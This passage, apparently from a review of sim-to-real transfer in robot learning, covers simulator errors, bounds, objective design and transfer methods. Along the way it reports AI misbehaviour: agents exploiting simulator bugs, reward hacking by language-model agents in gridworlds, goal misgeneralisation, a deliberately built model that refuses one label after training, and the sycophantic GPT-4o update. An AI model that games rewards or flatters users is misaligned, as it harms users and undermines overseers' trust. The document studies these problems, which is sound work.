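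Acosta and colleagues tested simulated dynamics against recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They adjusted the friction, stiffness and damping in each simulator until its tosses matched the recordings as closely as possible. The remaining position error averaged 13.5 per cent of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9 per cent in Bullet and 25.1 per cent in MuJoCo, or roughly 1.4 to 2.5 cm. Average rotation errors ranged from 16.5 to 21.7 degrees. Acosta and colleagues considered the match surprisingly good for impacts with little bounce, but the simulators generally failed to reproduce bouncing. Shorter time steps did not improve the predictions, which suggests that the errors came from the contact models rather than the integration.

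Tilting the table until the cube slid gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but the simulations matched the experiment best with values of 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. Each fitted value partly compensated for other errors in the model, so entering a carefully measured coefficient will not give the most accurate simulation. A fitted value may also be wrong for a different object or kind of collision. Tuning by hand was still normal practice years later. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) describes manually setting contact and inertia values to match recorded cube tosses before using the simulator to train a neural network that predicts motion.

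Some conditions change a robot's dynamics but never appear in its observations. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a robot that gets the same readings on snow as on dry ground, although the same step has different results. Wear and heat also change the robot, so a simulator that matches a new robot will gradually stop matching it.

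### How small errors grow

A simulator's small errors at each step can add up to a large error over a whole episode. If a real cleaning robot drifts 1 mm further to the left per step than the simulated one, after 1,000 steps it is a metre from the simulated robot's position, among furniture that the simulated robot never approached.

A theorem called the simulation lemma, which dates from 2002, limits how much such errors can matter. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a version for cost:

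$$|C_{\text{real}}(\pi) - C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The left side is the difference between the expected discounted cost of policy π in the real world and in the simulator. c_max is the largest possible cost of a single step, and γ is the discount factor. The error in the starting states, ε₀, and the error in the dynamics, ε_T, both measure the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong states. If a real robot slips on 3 per cent of its steps and the simulated one slips on 2 per cent, the error is 1 per cent. A 1 per cent error in the friction coefficient, however, might change the chance of slipping by much more or not at all.

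Suppose c_max is 1, γ is 0.99 and the starting states are exactly right, so the largest possible total cost is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. A dynamics error of 1 per cent means that on each step, one time in a hundred, the real robot may end up somewhere the simulator did not predict. At worst, this turns a future with no cost into one with a cost of 100, which adds 0.01 × 100 × 0.99, or 0.99, to the expected total. This can happen at every step, and the discounted steps together count as much as 100 undiscounted ones, so the bound is 100 × 0.99, or 99. That rules out almost nothing, because the total cost cannot exceed 100 anyway. With a dynamics error of 0.01 per cent, the bound is about 1.

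If the cost limit is 25 and a policy's cost in the simulator is 20, the bound guarantees safety only if the dynamics error is at most about 0.05 per cent. Few designers could show that a simulator of an office is that accurate.

The bound is so loose partly because of how the proof adds up errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument misplaces another 1 per cent of the total probability at every step, so that after 200 steps it has misplaced 200 per cent. They track the probability that the simulator still has right. If the error is at most 1 per cent in every state, at least 99 per cent of that probability survives each step, so at least 37 per cent is left after 100 steps. This gives a lower bound on the damage than the standard lemma does, and no smaller one is possible under the same assumptions. The table compares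 the two for a 1 per cent dynamics error:

| Discount factor | Largest possible cost | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Both bounds get much worse when the distant future matters more. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. For an error of 0.01 per cent and γ = 0.99, the two bounds are almost the same, at about 1.

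Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is the best possible with a two-state example. In a version stated in terms of cost, the simulated robot stays in a harmless state forever. The real robot has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state it can never leave, with a cost of 1 on every later step. The simulator predicts a cost of 0, but the true expected cost is about 50.

Most real mistakes are less permanent. If the robot in this example always got out of the bad state after one step, its expected cost would be about 1 instead of 50, with the same dynamics error. A policy that keeps observing and correcting recovers like this all the time. For example, a robot that has drifted left sees the wall and steers right. The worst case also requires every error to push towards harm, but many real errors are harmless or cancel out. Policies can therefore work well in the real world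 even when the bound gives no useful guarantee. The control policies in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) trained in simulation on shots defined by recorded real play, and the robot continued to perform well over hours of games against people it had not played before.

The theorem can also exaggerate a harmless error, because it ignores distance. If the simulator always puts a ball 1 mm from where it really lands, the predicted and actual positions never coincide, so the dynamics error counts as 100 per cent. Lobel and Parr mention other bounds that measure how far predictions are from reality, which suits smooth motion better, though a 1 mm error can still change the outcome near a ledge or a socket.

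### Why training seeks out the errors

The simulation lemma applies to a given policy, but training selects a policy by its simulated score, which favours policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose 1,000 policies would each clean 70 per cent of rooms in the real office, and the simulator's errors raise or lower their scores at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-scoring policy in the simulator would score about 86 on average, with the extra 16 points due entirely to simulator error. An error that makes a good policy look bad distorts the estimate of the winner's performance less, because the learner drops that policy.

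Reinforcement learning strengthens this effect because the learner can repeatedly return to an error that increases its reward. Suppose the contact calculation gives the cleaning robot a small shove forward whenever it wedges its mop under a table leg. A policy that moves at random would rarely do this, but once it did, training would reward the move, and the robot would soon do it at every table. In Tangri and Calliess's version of the lemma, ε_T is an average over the states the policy visits in simulation, so the same simulator can have a small error for an untrained policy and a large one for the trained policy.

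Optimisation also doubles the possible loss. Lobel and Parr compare the policy that is best in the simulator with the one that is truly best. The simulator may overestimate the first policy's value by as much as the bound and underestimate the second's by the same amount, so the chosen policy can fall short of the best by up to twice the bound. With a dynamics error of 0.01 per cent and γ = 0.99, twice the bound is still only about 2 points out of 100.

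Researchers have known for decades that optimization can exploit bugs in simulated physics. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures that could swim and walk, warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) that evolution would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy into the simulation, even a rounding error. His creatures improved through selection and mutation rather than reinforcement learning, but both methods favor behavior that scores well, even when it relies on a bug.

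In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The seekers used ramps to climb over walls, so the hiders learned to exploit the contact physics and push the ramps out of the arena. The seekers also learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the floor, and the box moved with it. Nobody had planned these tactics, and they emerged only after a lot of training.

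Both experiments ran only in simulation, where an exploit does no damage. A real robot that tried to ride a box this way would stay where it was, and one that had learned to wedge its mop under a table leg might break the table. Fixing a bug removes one exploit, but the agent may find another with further training. Engineers therefore also vary the simulator's settings during training, so that a trick that depends on one exact setting no longer earns reward.

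### Why walking transfers more easily than handling objects

Aljalbout and colleagues credit simulation with enabling four-legged robots to walk very robustly over difficult ground, but they describe errors in simulated contact as particularly troublesome for robots that handle objects. Walking also involves contact at every step, so the difference must be how much the result depends on the details of that contact.

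Besides the cube, Acosta and colleagues simulated 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, starting each simulation just before the feet hit the ground. Drake and MuJoCo both reproduced most of the robot's motion, and a wide range of contact settings did about equally well. Errors in modeling the robot itself, such as its springs and joint damping, seemed to limit accuracy more than the contact settings did. The comparison covered only 50 milliseconds around each landing and replayed recorded motor forces, so it provides little evidence of whether a policy would keep the robot upright afterwards. But the results suggest that an engineer can model ground contact somewhat inaccurately and still predict how a heavy robot lands.

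Gripping is less forgiving. Suppose a robot lifts the 0.37 kg cube between two fingers, and the friction between fingers and cube is the same as the friction between cube and table. The grip holds only if

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where μ is the friction coefficient, N is the force from each finger and mg is the cube's weight, about 3.6 newtons. At Bullet's best-fit friction of 0.36, each finger needs to press with 5 newtons. At the measured friction of 0.18, it needs 10. A policy that learned in the simulator to squeeze with 6 newtons would lift the cube every time there and drop it every time in reality. It could squeeze much harder to be safe, but not if the object were an egg.

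Walking tolerates larger errors in simulated friction than handling objects does. If a robot's gait needs a friction coefficient of 0.2 to avoid slipping, the robot walks in much the same way on a floor with a coefficient of 0.5 as on one with 0.8. The robot's weight presses its foot down, and if the foot slips a little, the next step can correct it, whereas a robot that drops a glass can't correct the mistake. Handling also involves objects whose weight, shape and softness the designer may not know, while the walking robot's body stays the same.

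These tendencies have many exceptions. Da and colleagues report that walking policies trained in simulators often fail on real robots, and ice removes the spare friction that lets a walking robot tolerate errors. Aljalbout and colleagues list successful transfers in assembly and in handling objects with robot hands. For tasks with the tightest fits, engineers can avoid simulating contact altogether, as the Berkeley team did by training robot arms to push memory cards into real motherboards.

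## When the simulated objective leaves out what people value

Improving a simulator's physics does not add a penalty that is missing from the objective. If nobody penalized unplugging the freezer, the cleaning robot can do it without losing reward even in a perfect simulator, and it will then do the same in the real office.

Two recent theories of safe transfer rule this problem out by assuming that the simulator has the same reward and cost functions as the real world. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only the dynamics differ. It proves that a policy can stay within its cost limit in the real world if its training in varied simulators adds a cost wherever those simulators disagree. Tangri and Calliess allow the starting states to differ as well, and they check each new policy against records of a baseline policy that is already running safely. Because they read costs from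 these real records, their guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, but the records contain only the harms that someone arranged to log.

Let c be the recorded cost of a step and u the harm that people care about but nobody records. The full expected harm of a policy π in the real world is then

$$H(\pi) = C_{\text{real}}(\pi) + U_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

where C and U are the discounted totals of c and u. Both proofs limit only C. With γ = 0.99, a robot that does an unrecorded harm of size 1 on 5 per cent of its steps has a U of 5, however accurate the simulator is. If its recorded cost is 24 and the limit is 25, it passes, although the full harm is 29.

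Some omissions are mundane, such as delays and usage fees. According to *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, language models that act through software tools learn to ignore both if the simulated tools are instant and free.

Objectives can go wrong between simulation and deployment in three ways. The simulated objective may leave out a harm. The reward may be right, but the policy may have learned a different goal that earned the same reward during training. Or people in the new setting may weigh harms differently from the people who designed the objective.

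### Harms that nobody counted

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small grid worlds to study problems like the first of these. Each has a reward that the learner sees and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. In one world, the learner earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box blocks the direct path. The learner can push the box down into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, or take two more steps to go around and push it sideways, which leaves room to push it back. The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box stuck in a corner, but the reward doesn't include this penalty.

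Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the scores for each route:

| Route | Reward | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Walk round and push it sideways | 43 | 43 |

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, and both learned to ignore whether the box could be moved back. The researchers had expected this, since the algorithms had no mechanism for avoiding it. They also explained that further training does not fix the problem because trapping the box, unlike falling into lava, does not reduce the learner's reward.

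Language models can also do poorly in these grid worlds, even though they know a good deal about accidents. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions to four models from 2025 without stating the objective or any safety rule. In one world, the short route crosses a tile that carries a 30-point penalty, but the penalty appears in the reward only when a supervisor is present. All four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of reward but only 13.4 of performance. When the researchers trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, reward rose but performance did not improve and sometimes fell.

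The test is harsh, because the models were given no information that the tile mattered when the supervisor was away. But a robot is in the same position when its designers forget to penalize something harmful. A good score can also be an accident. One model scored very well in a world that tests whether a learner lets people switch it off, but it had walked onto the shutdown tile because it mistook the tile for something to collect.

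### Penalties for side effects

Designers cannot list every harm in advance, so some researchers have proposed penalising change in general. In a simple version, the learner maximises

$$\text{total reward} - \beta\, d(s_T, s_T^{0})$$

where s_T is the state at the end of the episode and s_T⁰ is the state the world would have been in if the learner had done nothing. The function d measures the difference between the two, and β sets the price of that difference.

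In the box world, let d be 1 if the box can no longer return to its starting square and 0 if it can. Pushing the box into the corner then scores 45 − β, and walking round scores 43. The learner walks round whenever β is above 2.

This penalty works only because d was chosen to reflect which changes matter. Suppose d instead counts how many squares the box has moved. Both routes move it by one square, so both lose β, and the learner pushes the box into the corner however large β is. Leike and colleagues warned that such penalties are likely to be sensitive to the choice of variables and distance measure. Someone has to judge which changes matter, and irreversibility is not always a good guide. Shredding a contract and shredding junk mail are both irreversible, but usually only the first matters.

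The comparison with doing nothing also causes problems. If the cleaning robot does nothing, the floor stays dirty, so a clean floor counts as a side effect. With a large enough β, the robot does best by leaving the dirt alone, or by cleaning the floor to collect its reward and then putting the dirt back. Leike and colleagues suggested comparing with a past state that people consider desirable, but someone then has to choose that state.

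### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can pursue the wrong goal even if the designers left nothing out of the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the learner dodges enemies and obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the learner still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end. The reward was the same as in training, when running right had earned just as much as seeking the coin and seems to have been easier to learn.

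Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable policy can bring about much worse states. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that goal misgeneralisation can also occur together with a faulty reward.

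Success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5 per cent. The difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

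More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But in both cases the researchers knew which feature to vary.

Situations that reveal a wrong goal must also be common enough in training. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and only a share α of training levels separate the true goal from a substitute. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a policy pursuing the substitute then loses at most α on average, even if it fails every one of those levels. If α is 1 per cent, the policy can score within 0.01 of the maximum in training and still have the wrong goal.

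In their experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal in two of three grid tasks until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the right one. The third task needed only 1 per cent. The researchers also tried training more on the levels where the policy fell furthest short of the best possible score, so that rare levels came up more often if the policy failed them. The strongest version learned the right goal even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals, but it needed the best possible score for every level. When it had to estimate those scores, it did worse than ordinary training on one task. The method also needs the reward to be right in rare situations, which a designer is least likely to have checked.

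It is hard to predict which substitute goal a policy will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it relied more on colour than on shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, and these agents tended to rely more on shape.

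Most of Brown and Young's agents trained on one goal and then on another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second goal did not share. A robot trained for a warehouse and then retrained for a hospital might keep some warehouse habits. The agents' preferences were also fairly consistent. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90 per cent of the other pairs. Testers could therefore learn something about a policy's goals by offering it choices that never came up in training.

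In an extreme case, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a language model to fail in this way (*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*). They trained it to respond about half the time as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero, because the training selected Alice, who earned more reward on A but refuses B. In another version, training on tasks labelled 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027. Since the researchers planted these behaviours, the experiments show that training can make a model worse at the same task in another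 setting, but not how often this happens naturally.

### People who weigh harms differently

Even a complete list of harms needs weights, and these can vary from place to place. Suppose the cleaning robot can take direct routes, which bring it close to people, or wide ones, which block the corridor for longer. Office workers hardly mind a close pass but hate waiting, so the designers set a cost of 0.2 per close pass and 1 per minute of blocked corridor. On a hospital ward, where many patients are unsteady on their feet, the staff would choose 1 per close pass and 0.5 per minute. Here are some invented figures for an hour's work:

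| Policy | Close passes | Minutes blocked | Cost by office weights | Cost by ward weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30 | 2 | 8 | 31 |
| Wide | 5 | 12 | 13 | 11 |

With a limit of 15, the direct policy is safe in the office but far over the limit on the ward, although the robot moves the same way in both. If the hospital kept the office's weights, it would measure no sim-to-real gap. People can also disagree about what counts as a close pass, because half a metre may seem polite in one place and rude in another.

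A single total also doesn't show who bears the risk. An expected cost of 10 might mean one fright each for ten visitors or ten frights for the same night porter, and both count the same toward the cost limit. A designer could give each group its own limit, but would first have to decide which groups to count.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Commercial chatbots face the problem of differing preferences on a huge scale. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies that term to AI models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which explained the withdrawal just afterward, noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all.

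OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

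The company had several ways to catch the problem before release:

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no test for sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly designed to catch harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

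OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good metrics and released the update on 24 and 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the model uncritically praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had responded by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

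The misleading trial used real people, so a simulator can't explain its results. It measured whether people liked the model, which they did. A user whose delusion the model endorsed might even have given it a thumbs-up. The case resembles the box world, with approval as the visible reward and the user's longer-term welfare as the hidden performance. The evidence about the cause is weaker here, because it comes from the company itself, which called its explanation an early assessment.

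OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests cover one harm that earlier release checks left out, and giving testers more power to stop a release could catch others that still have no test.

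### Learning costs, asking and adjusting

Designers can try to learn what the objective leaves out through feedback from people where the system will work. Gallego tested a very simple form of feedback in the box world and four others. In each of three rounds, a language model attempted the task three times, received a warning after every dangerous step, and then wrote rules for itself. It usually learned to walk around the box, scoring 43 on both measures. Without warnings, it kept pushing the box into the corner, and one of its rules was never to move away from the goal.

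The warnings did not have to explain the danger, so someone who couldn't write a safety rule could still give them. But Gallego generated them from the hidden performance function, so they never missed a danger, whereas a real person sometimes would. False alarms on 10 per cent of the safe steps brought the box-world performance back down to 35.

The thumbs-up signal in ChatGPT was also feedback from people, so it matters how designers use such feedback. Gallego kept warnings separate from reward, as a CMDP does with cost, while OpenAI blended approval into the reward, which seems to have weakened another signal. It also matters whom designers ask, because the manager who rates the cleaning robot may give a high score to a fast policy that frightens the night porter.

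A system can also ask when it is unsure. Leike and colleagues describe a method in which the learner treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designers want and asks a person when their intention is unclear. If no situation available before deployment would separate the right goal from the wrong one, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest looking to research on asking experts for help in unfamiliar situations. But a policy with the wrong goal may not register any uncertainty. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin as competently as ever. A learner would have to track several goals that fit its training, such as reaching the coin and reaching the wall, and ask when they call for different actions.

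Finally, people can adjust a system after deployment. OpenAI promised ChatGPT users a choice of default personalities and said it was exploring ways to gather democratic feedback on the defaults. For a robot under a cost limit, people could adjust the limit. Ward staff might want to lower it from 25 to 10 after a week of near misses. However, both As and colleagues and Tangri and Calliess assume a fixed limit. A proof that the expected cost stays below 25 also covers any higher limit, but not 10, so engineers would have to train or test the policy again. Changing the weights in the cost is easier if the robot has logged raw events, such as its distance from each person it passed, because engineers can then recalculate the cost from old records.

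Someone also has to decide who may make these adjustments. The people who tried the sycophantic model seemed to like it, so user control alone might not have prevented the harm. The people a robot passes in the corridor are also often not its users. A hospital could let any patient or porter lower the limit but require a safety officer's approval to raise it.

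## Methods for making simulated training carry over

Correcting the objective leaves the physics as it was. A cleaning robot with the right cost limit for a hospital ward can still slide into a patient if it learned to drive on a simulated floor with more grip than the real one. Engineers have several ways to deal with such mismatches, and they often combine them:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
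|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | A range for each uncertain simulator setting | One policy that does well on average across the ranges | Rare or missing settings, and ranges that are too wide |
| System identification | Recordings of the real robot moving | A simulator with settings that match the recordings | Settings the recordings cannot tell apart, and later wear |
| Real-to-sim | Scans and recordings of a real place | A simulated copy of that place | Properties a scan does not show, such as weight |
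| Online adaptation | The robot's own recent motion | A policy that adjusts to present conditions | Conditions unlike any in training, and accidents on the first slip |
| Grounded action transformation | Recordings from both the robot and the simulator | A simulator in which actions have realistic effects | Chance effects, and states missing from the recordings |
| Multi-fidelity policy gradients | A few real trials and many simulated ones | Less noisy policy updates | Simulated trials that bear no relation to real ones |
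| Compliant hardware | A softer gripper or joint | A robot that tolerates small errors | Errors larger than the part can absorb |

### Varying the simulator

In domain randomisation, the program draws new settings for the simulator throughout training, such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting, from ranges that the designer has chosen. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the objective, which in simplified notation is

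$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[J(\pi; \xi)]$$

where ξ is one set of settings, p is the distribution they come from, and J(π; ξ) is the expected return of policy π under those settings. The designer does not need to know the real settings, as long as they resemble some that the policy has practised with.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to vision. They trained a neural network to locate objects on a table from hundreds of thousands of crude simulated images with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions. They relied on variety rather than realism, hoping that the real world would look to the network like one more variation. On 480 real webcam images, the network located geometric objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. That was accurate enough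 for a robot to pick objects out of clutter.

Other researchers soon randomised dynamics as well. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe how OpenAI combined both kinds of randomisation to train a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom, which turned objects in its fingers and later handled a Rubik's Cube. For the cube, OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation, which widens the randomisation ranges as the policy improves. Engineers now also use randomisation for machinery such as powertrains, where it helps damp vibration. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to language-model agents, which train with noisy text, failing tools and irrelevant tools instead of varied friction and lighting.

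*GzDRL* (2026) reports a small test that shows the usual trade-off between reward during training and robustness. A simulated quadrotor had to balance a pendulum, and the researchers varied the quadrotor's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10 per cent. The policy trained with this variation scored lower during training than one trained on fixed settings (398 against 428), but higher when both faced varied settings (643 against 440). The test took place entirely in simulation, so it shows robustness to those particular variations but not transfer to a real quadrotor.

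The main danger comes from the average in the objective. Suppose the cleaning robot trains on two floors, ordinary and slippery, and can learn one of two policies. The scores are invented, and −100 means that the robot slides into someone:

| Policy | Ordinary floor | Slippery floor | Average if 10% of episodes are slippery | Average if 50% are slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −100 | 80 | 0 |
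| Careful | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With slippery floors in 10 per cent of episodes, training selects the fast policy, although it hits someone every time the floor is slippery. In a ward that polishes its floor every night, that policy would score −100, not the training average of 80. Above 20 per cent, training selects the careful policy instead. With slippery floors in half the episodes, for example, a ward with an ordinary floor would get a policy that scores 40 points less there, to avoid a danger the ward does not have. The designer guesses what share of training episodes should have slippery floors, and that guess may have little to do with any real ward. Pessimistic versions of the method train for the worst settings instead of the average, which protects the polished ward but makes the robot more cautious everywhere else.

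The same problem occurs in real projects. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges by how far a humanoid's forward speed strayed from the commanded speed. The error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with ranges tuned in between. *Physical AI* adds that a range can contain the true value and still be of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it.

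The choice of settings to vary also matters. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and table height helped real robots more than varying the lighting, background or clutter, though varying everything together worked best. But randomisation covers only the settings the simulator includes. If the simulator does not model the battery, for example, randomising its other settings will not prepare the policy for a drop in voltage.

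### Fitting the simulator to the robot

A designer can use narrower ranges after finding out roughly where the true values lie. System identification does this by adjusting the simulator until it reproduces recordings of the real machine. Tobin and colleagues considered it time-consuming and error-prone, but parallel simulators have since made it much easier. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, describe a method for legged robots that needs about 20 seconds of recordings:

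1. The engineers hang the robot in the air and command its joints to swing back and forth, faster and faster, while they record the joint angles.
2. They replay the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot. Each copy has different guesses for the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of every joint, and for one overall delay. A robot with 12 joints has 49 such numbers.
3. An algorithm scores each copy by its average squared error in joint angle, makes new guesses close to the best ones, and repeats. This takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

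Bjelonic and colleagues then trained walking policies in the fitted simulator. They varied the ground and gave the robot random pushes but did not randomise the robot's own dynamics. They tested one policy on ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 53 kg, and the robot walked steadily. A policy from the unfitted simulator lost control within about three seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. A learned model of the motors, which needed torque sensors and more data, worked about as well as the new method.

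The new policy also used 32 per cent less energy per unit of weight and distance than an earlier one. Bjelonic and colleagues credit the accurate simulator, which let the robot walk with straighter knees because the policy did not have to cope with dynamics that the robot would never encounter. However, the earlier figure came from an older version of ANYmal, so the new policy may not account for the whole reduction.

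Different combinations of settings can produce the same motion, so a recording cannot always show which combination is right. If an engineer doubles a joint's inertia, its damping and the strength of its controller, the joint moves as before. Bjelonic and colleagues avoid this by fixing the controller's strength at its known value. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) presents a way to choose which motions to record so that the effects of different settings are easier to separate. On a real humanoid, the settings fitted this way gave better predictions of motions not in the recordings.

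Fitting a simulator to a recording also captures only what happened in that recording. A recording of legs swinging in the air contains no data on how a foot grips the floor. In another test, ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second in the fitted simulator but only about 3 on real ground, because the battery could not supply enough current.

Where no setting can account for an error, engineers can train a neural network to correct the simulator's predictions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) writes this as

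$$f_{\text{real}}(s, a) \approx f_{\text{sim}}(s, a) + g(s, a)$$

where f gives the next state after action a in state s, and g is the learned correction. The correction can absorb effects that nobody has modelled, but it may be wrong in states that the recordings do not include.

Identification and randomisation work well together. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends fitting the simulator first, then randomising around the remaining uncertainty. It warns against drawing each setting independently, because implausible combinations can teach a policy the wrong behaviour. He and Xu describe a 2018 project with a four-legged robot in which randomising the dynamics was not enough. The policy transferred only after the researchers improved their model of the motors.

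### Rebuilding a whole scene

Real-to-sim methods copy the robot's surroundings as well. RialTo, a system from 2024, turns scans of a real scene into a simulated copy with moving parts. It brings in human demonstrations, trains the policy in the copy with reinforcement learning, and transfers the trained policy back to the robot. According to He and Xu, this raised robustness by more than 67 percentage points over imitation learning across eight tasks.

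Another system, SplatSim, replaces the simulator's artificial images with reconstructions of the real scene. Policies trained on these images succeeded in 86.25 per cent of real trials, compared with 97.5 per cent for policies trained on real data. This is a good result for policies that had never practised in the real world, but they failed more than five times as often as those trained on real data.

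A scan records a cup's shape and colour but not its weight or how slippery it is. He and Xu stress that reconstructing a scene's appearance does not remove errors in simulated contact. In their review of the reality gap, Aljalbout and colleagues see a considerable gap even in inferring from images how doors and drawers move.

Companies now sell this approach. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) states that the company's robots learned complex manipulation tasks with "zero real-world training data" and then worked reliably for hours. The system does begin with recordings of the real robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of the task, but these go into the simulator instead of directly into the policy. These are early results reported by the company itself.

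### Adapting on the robot

Online adaptation aims to infer the current conditions from the robot's recent motion, so that the robot does not have to use either the fast or the careful policy on every floor. A robot that could tell which floor it was on could score 100 on ordinary floors and 60 on slippery ones, for an average of 96 if 10 per cent are slippery.

A well-known version is rapid motor adaptation, from 2021. During training, the simulator supplies the true conditions, such as friction and load, and a network compresses them into a short list of numbers for the policy. A second network learns to estimate the same numbers from the robot's recent states. The real robot has no access to the true conditions, so it uses the second network's estimate. He and Xu report that a small four-legged robot adapted within a fraction of a second. In a later project, a humanoid walked outdoors with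 no further training, using a policy that took in a longer history of observations and actions.

Adapting during operation helps with conditions that a single reading does not reveal, such as snow that gives the same readings as dry ground. But the robot must step on the snow before it can adapt, which is too late if the first slip causes an accident. The method also depends on training that covered similar conditions. For example, a network trained only to estimate friction and load has no good way to represent a loose wheel.

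### Correcting simulated actions

Grounded action transformation leaves the simulator's physics alone and changes the commands that go into it. Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, start by running the current policy on both the real robot and the simulated one. From the real recordings, they train a model f that predicts what an action will do on the real robot. From the simulated recordings, they train an inverse model that finds the command needed to produce a given result in the simulator. During training, each action a in state s becomes

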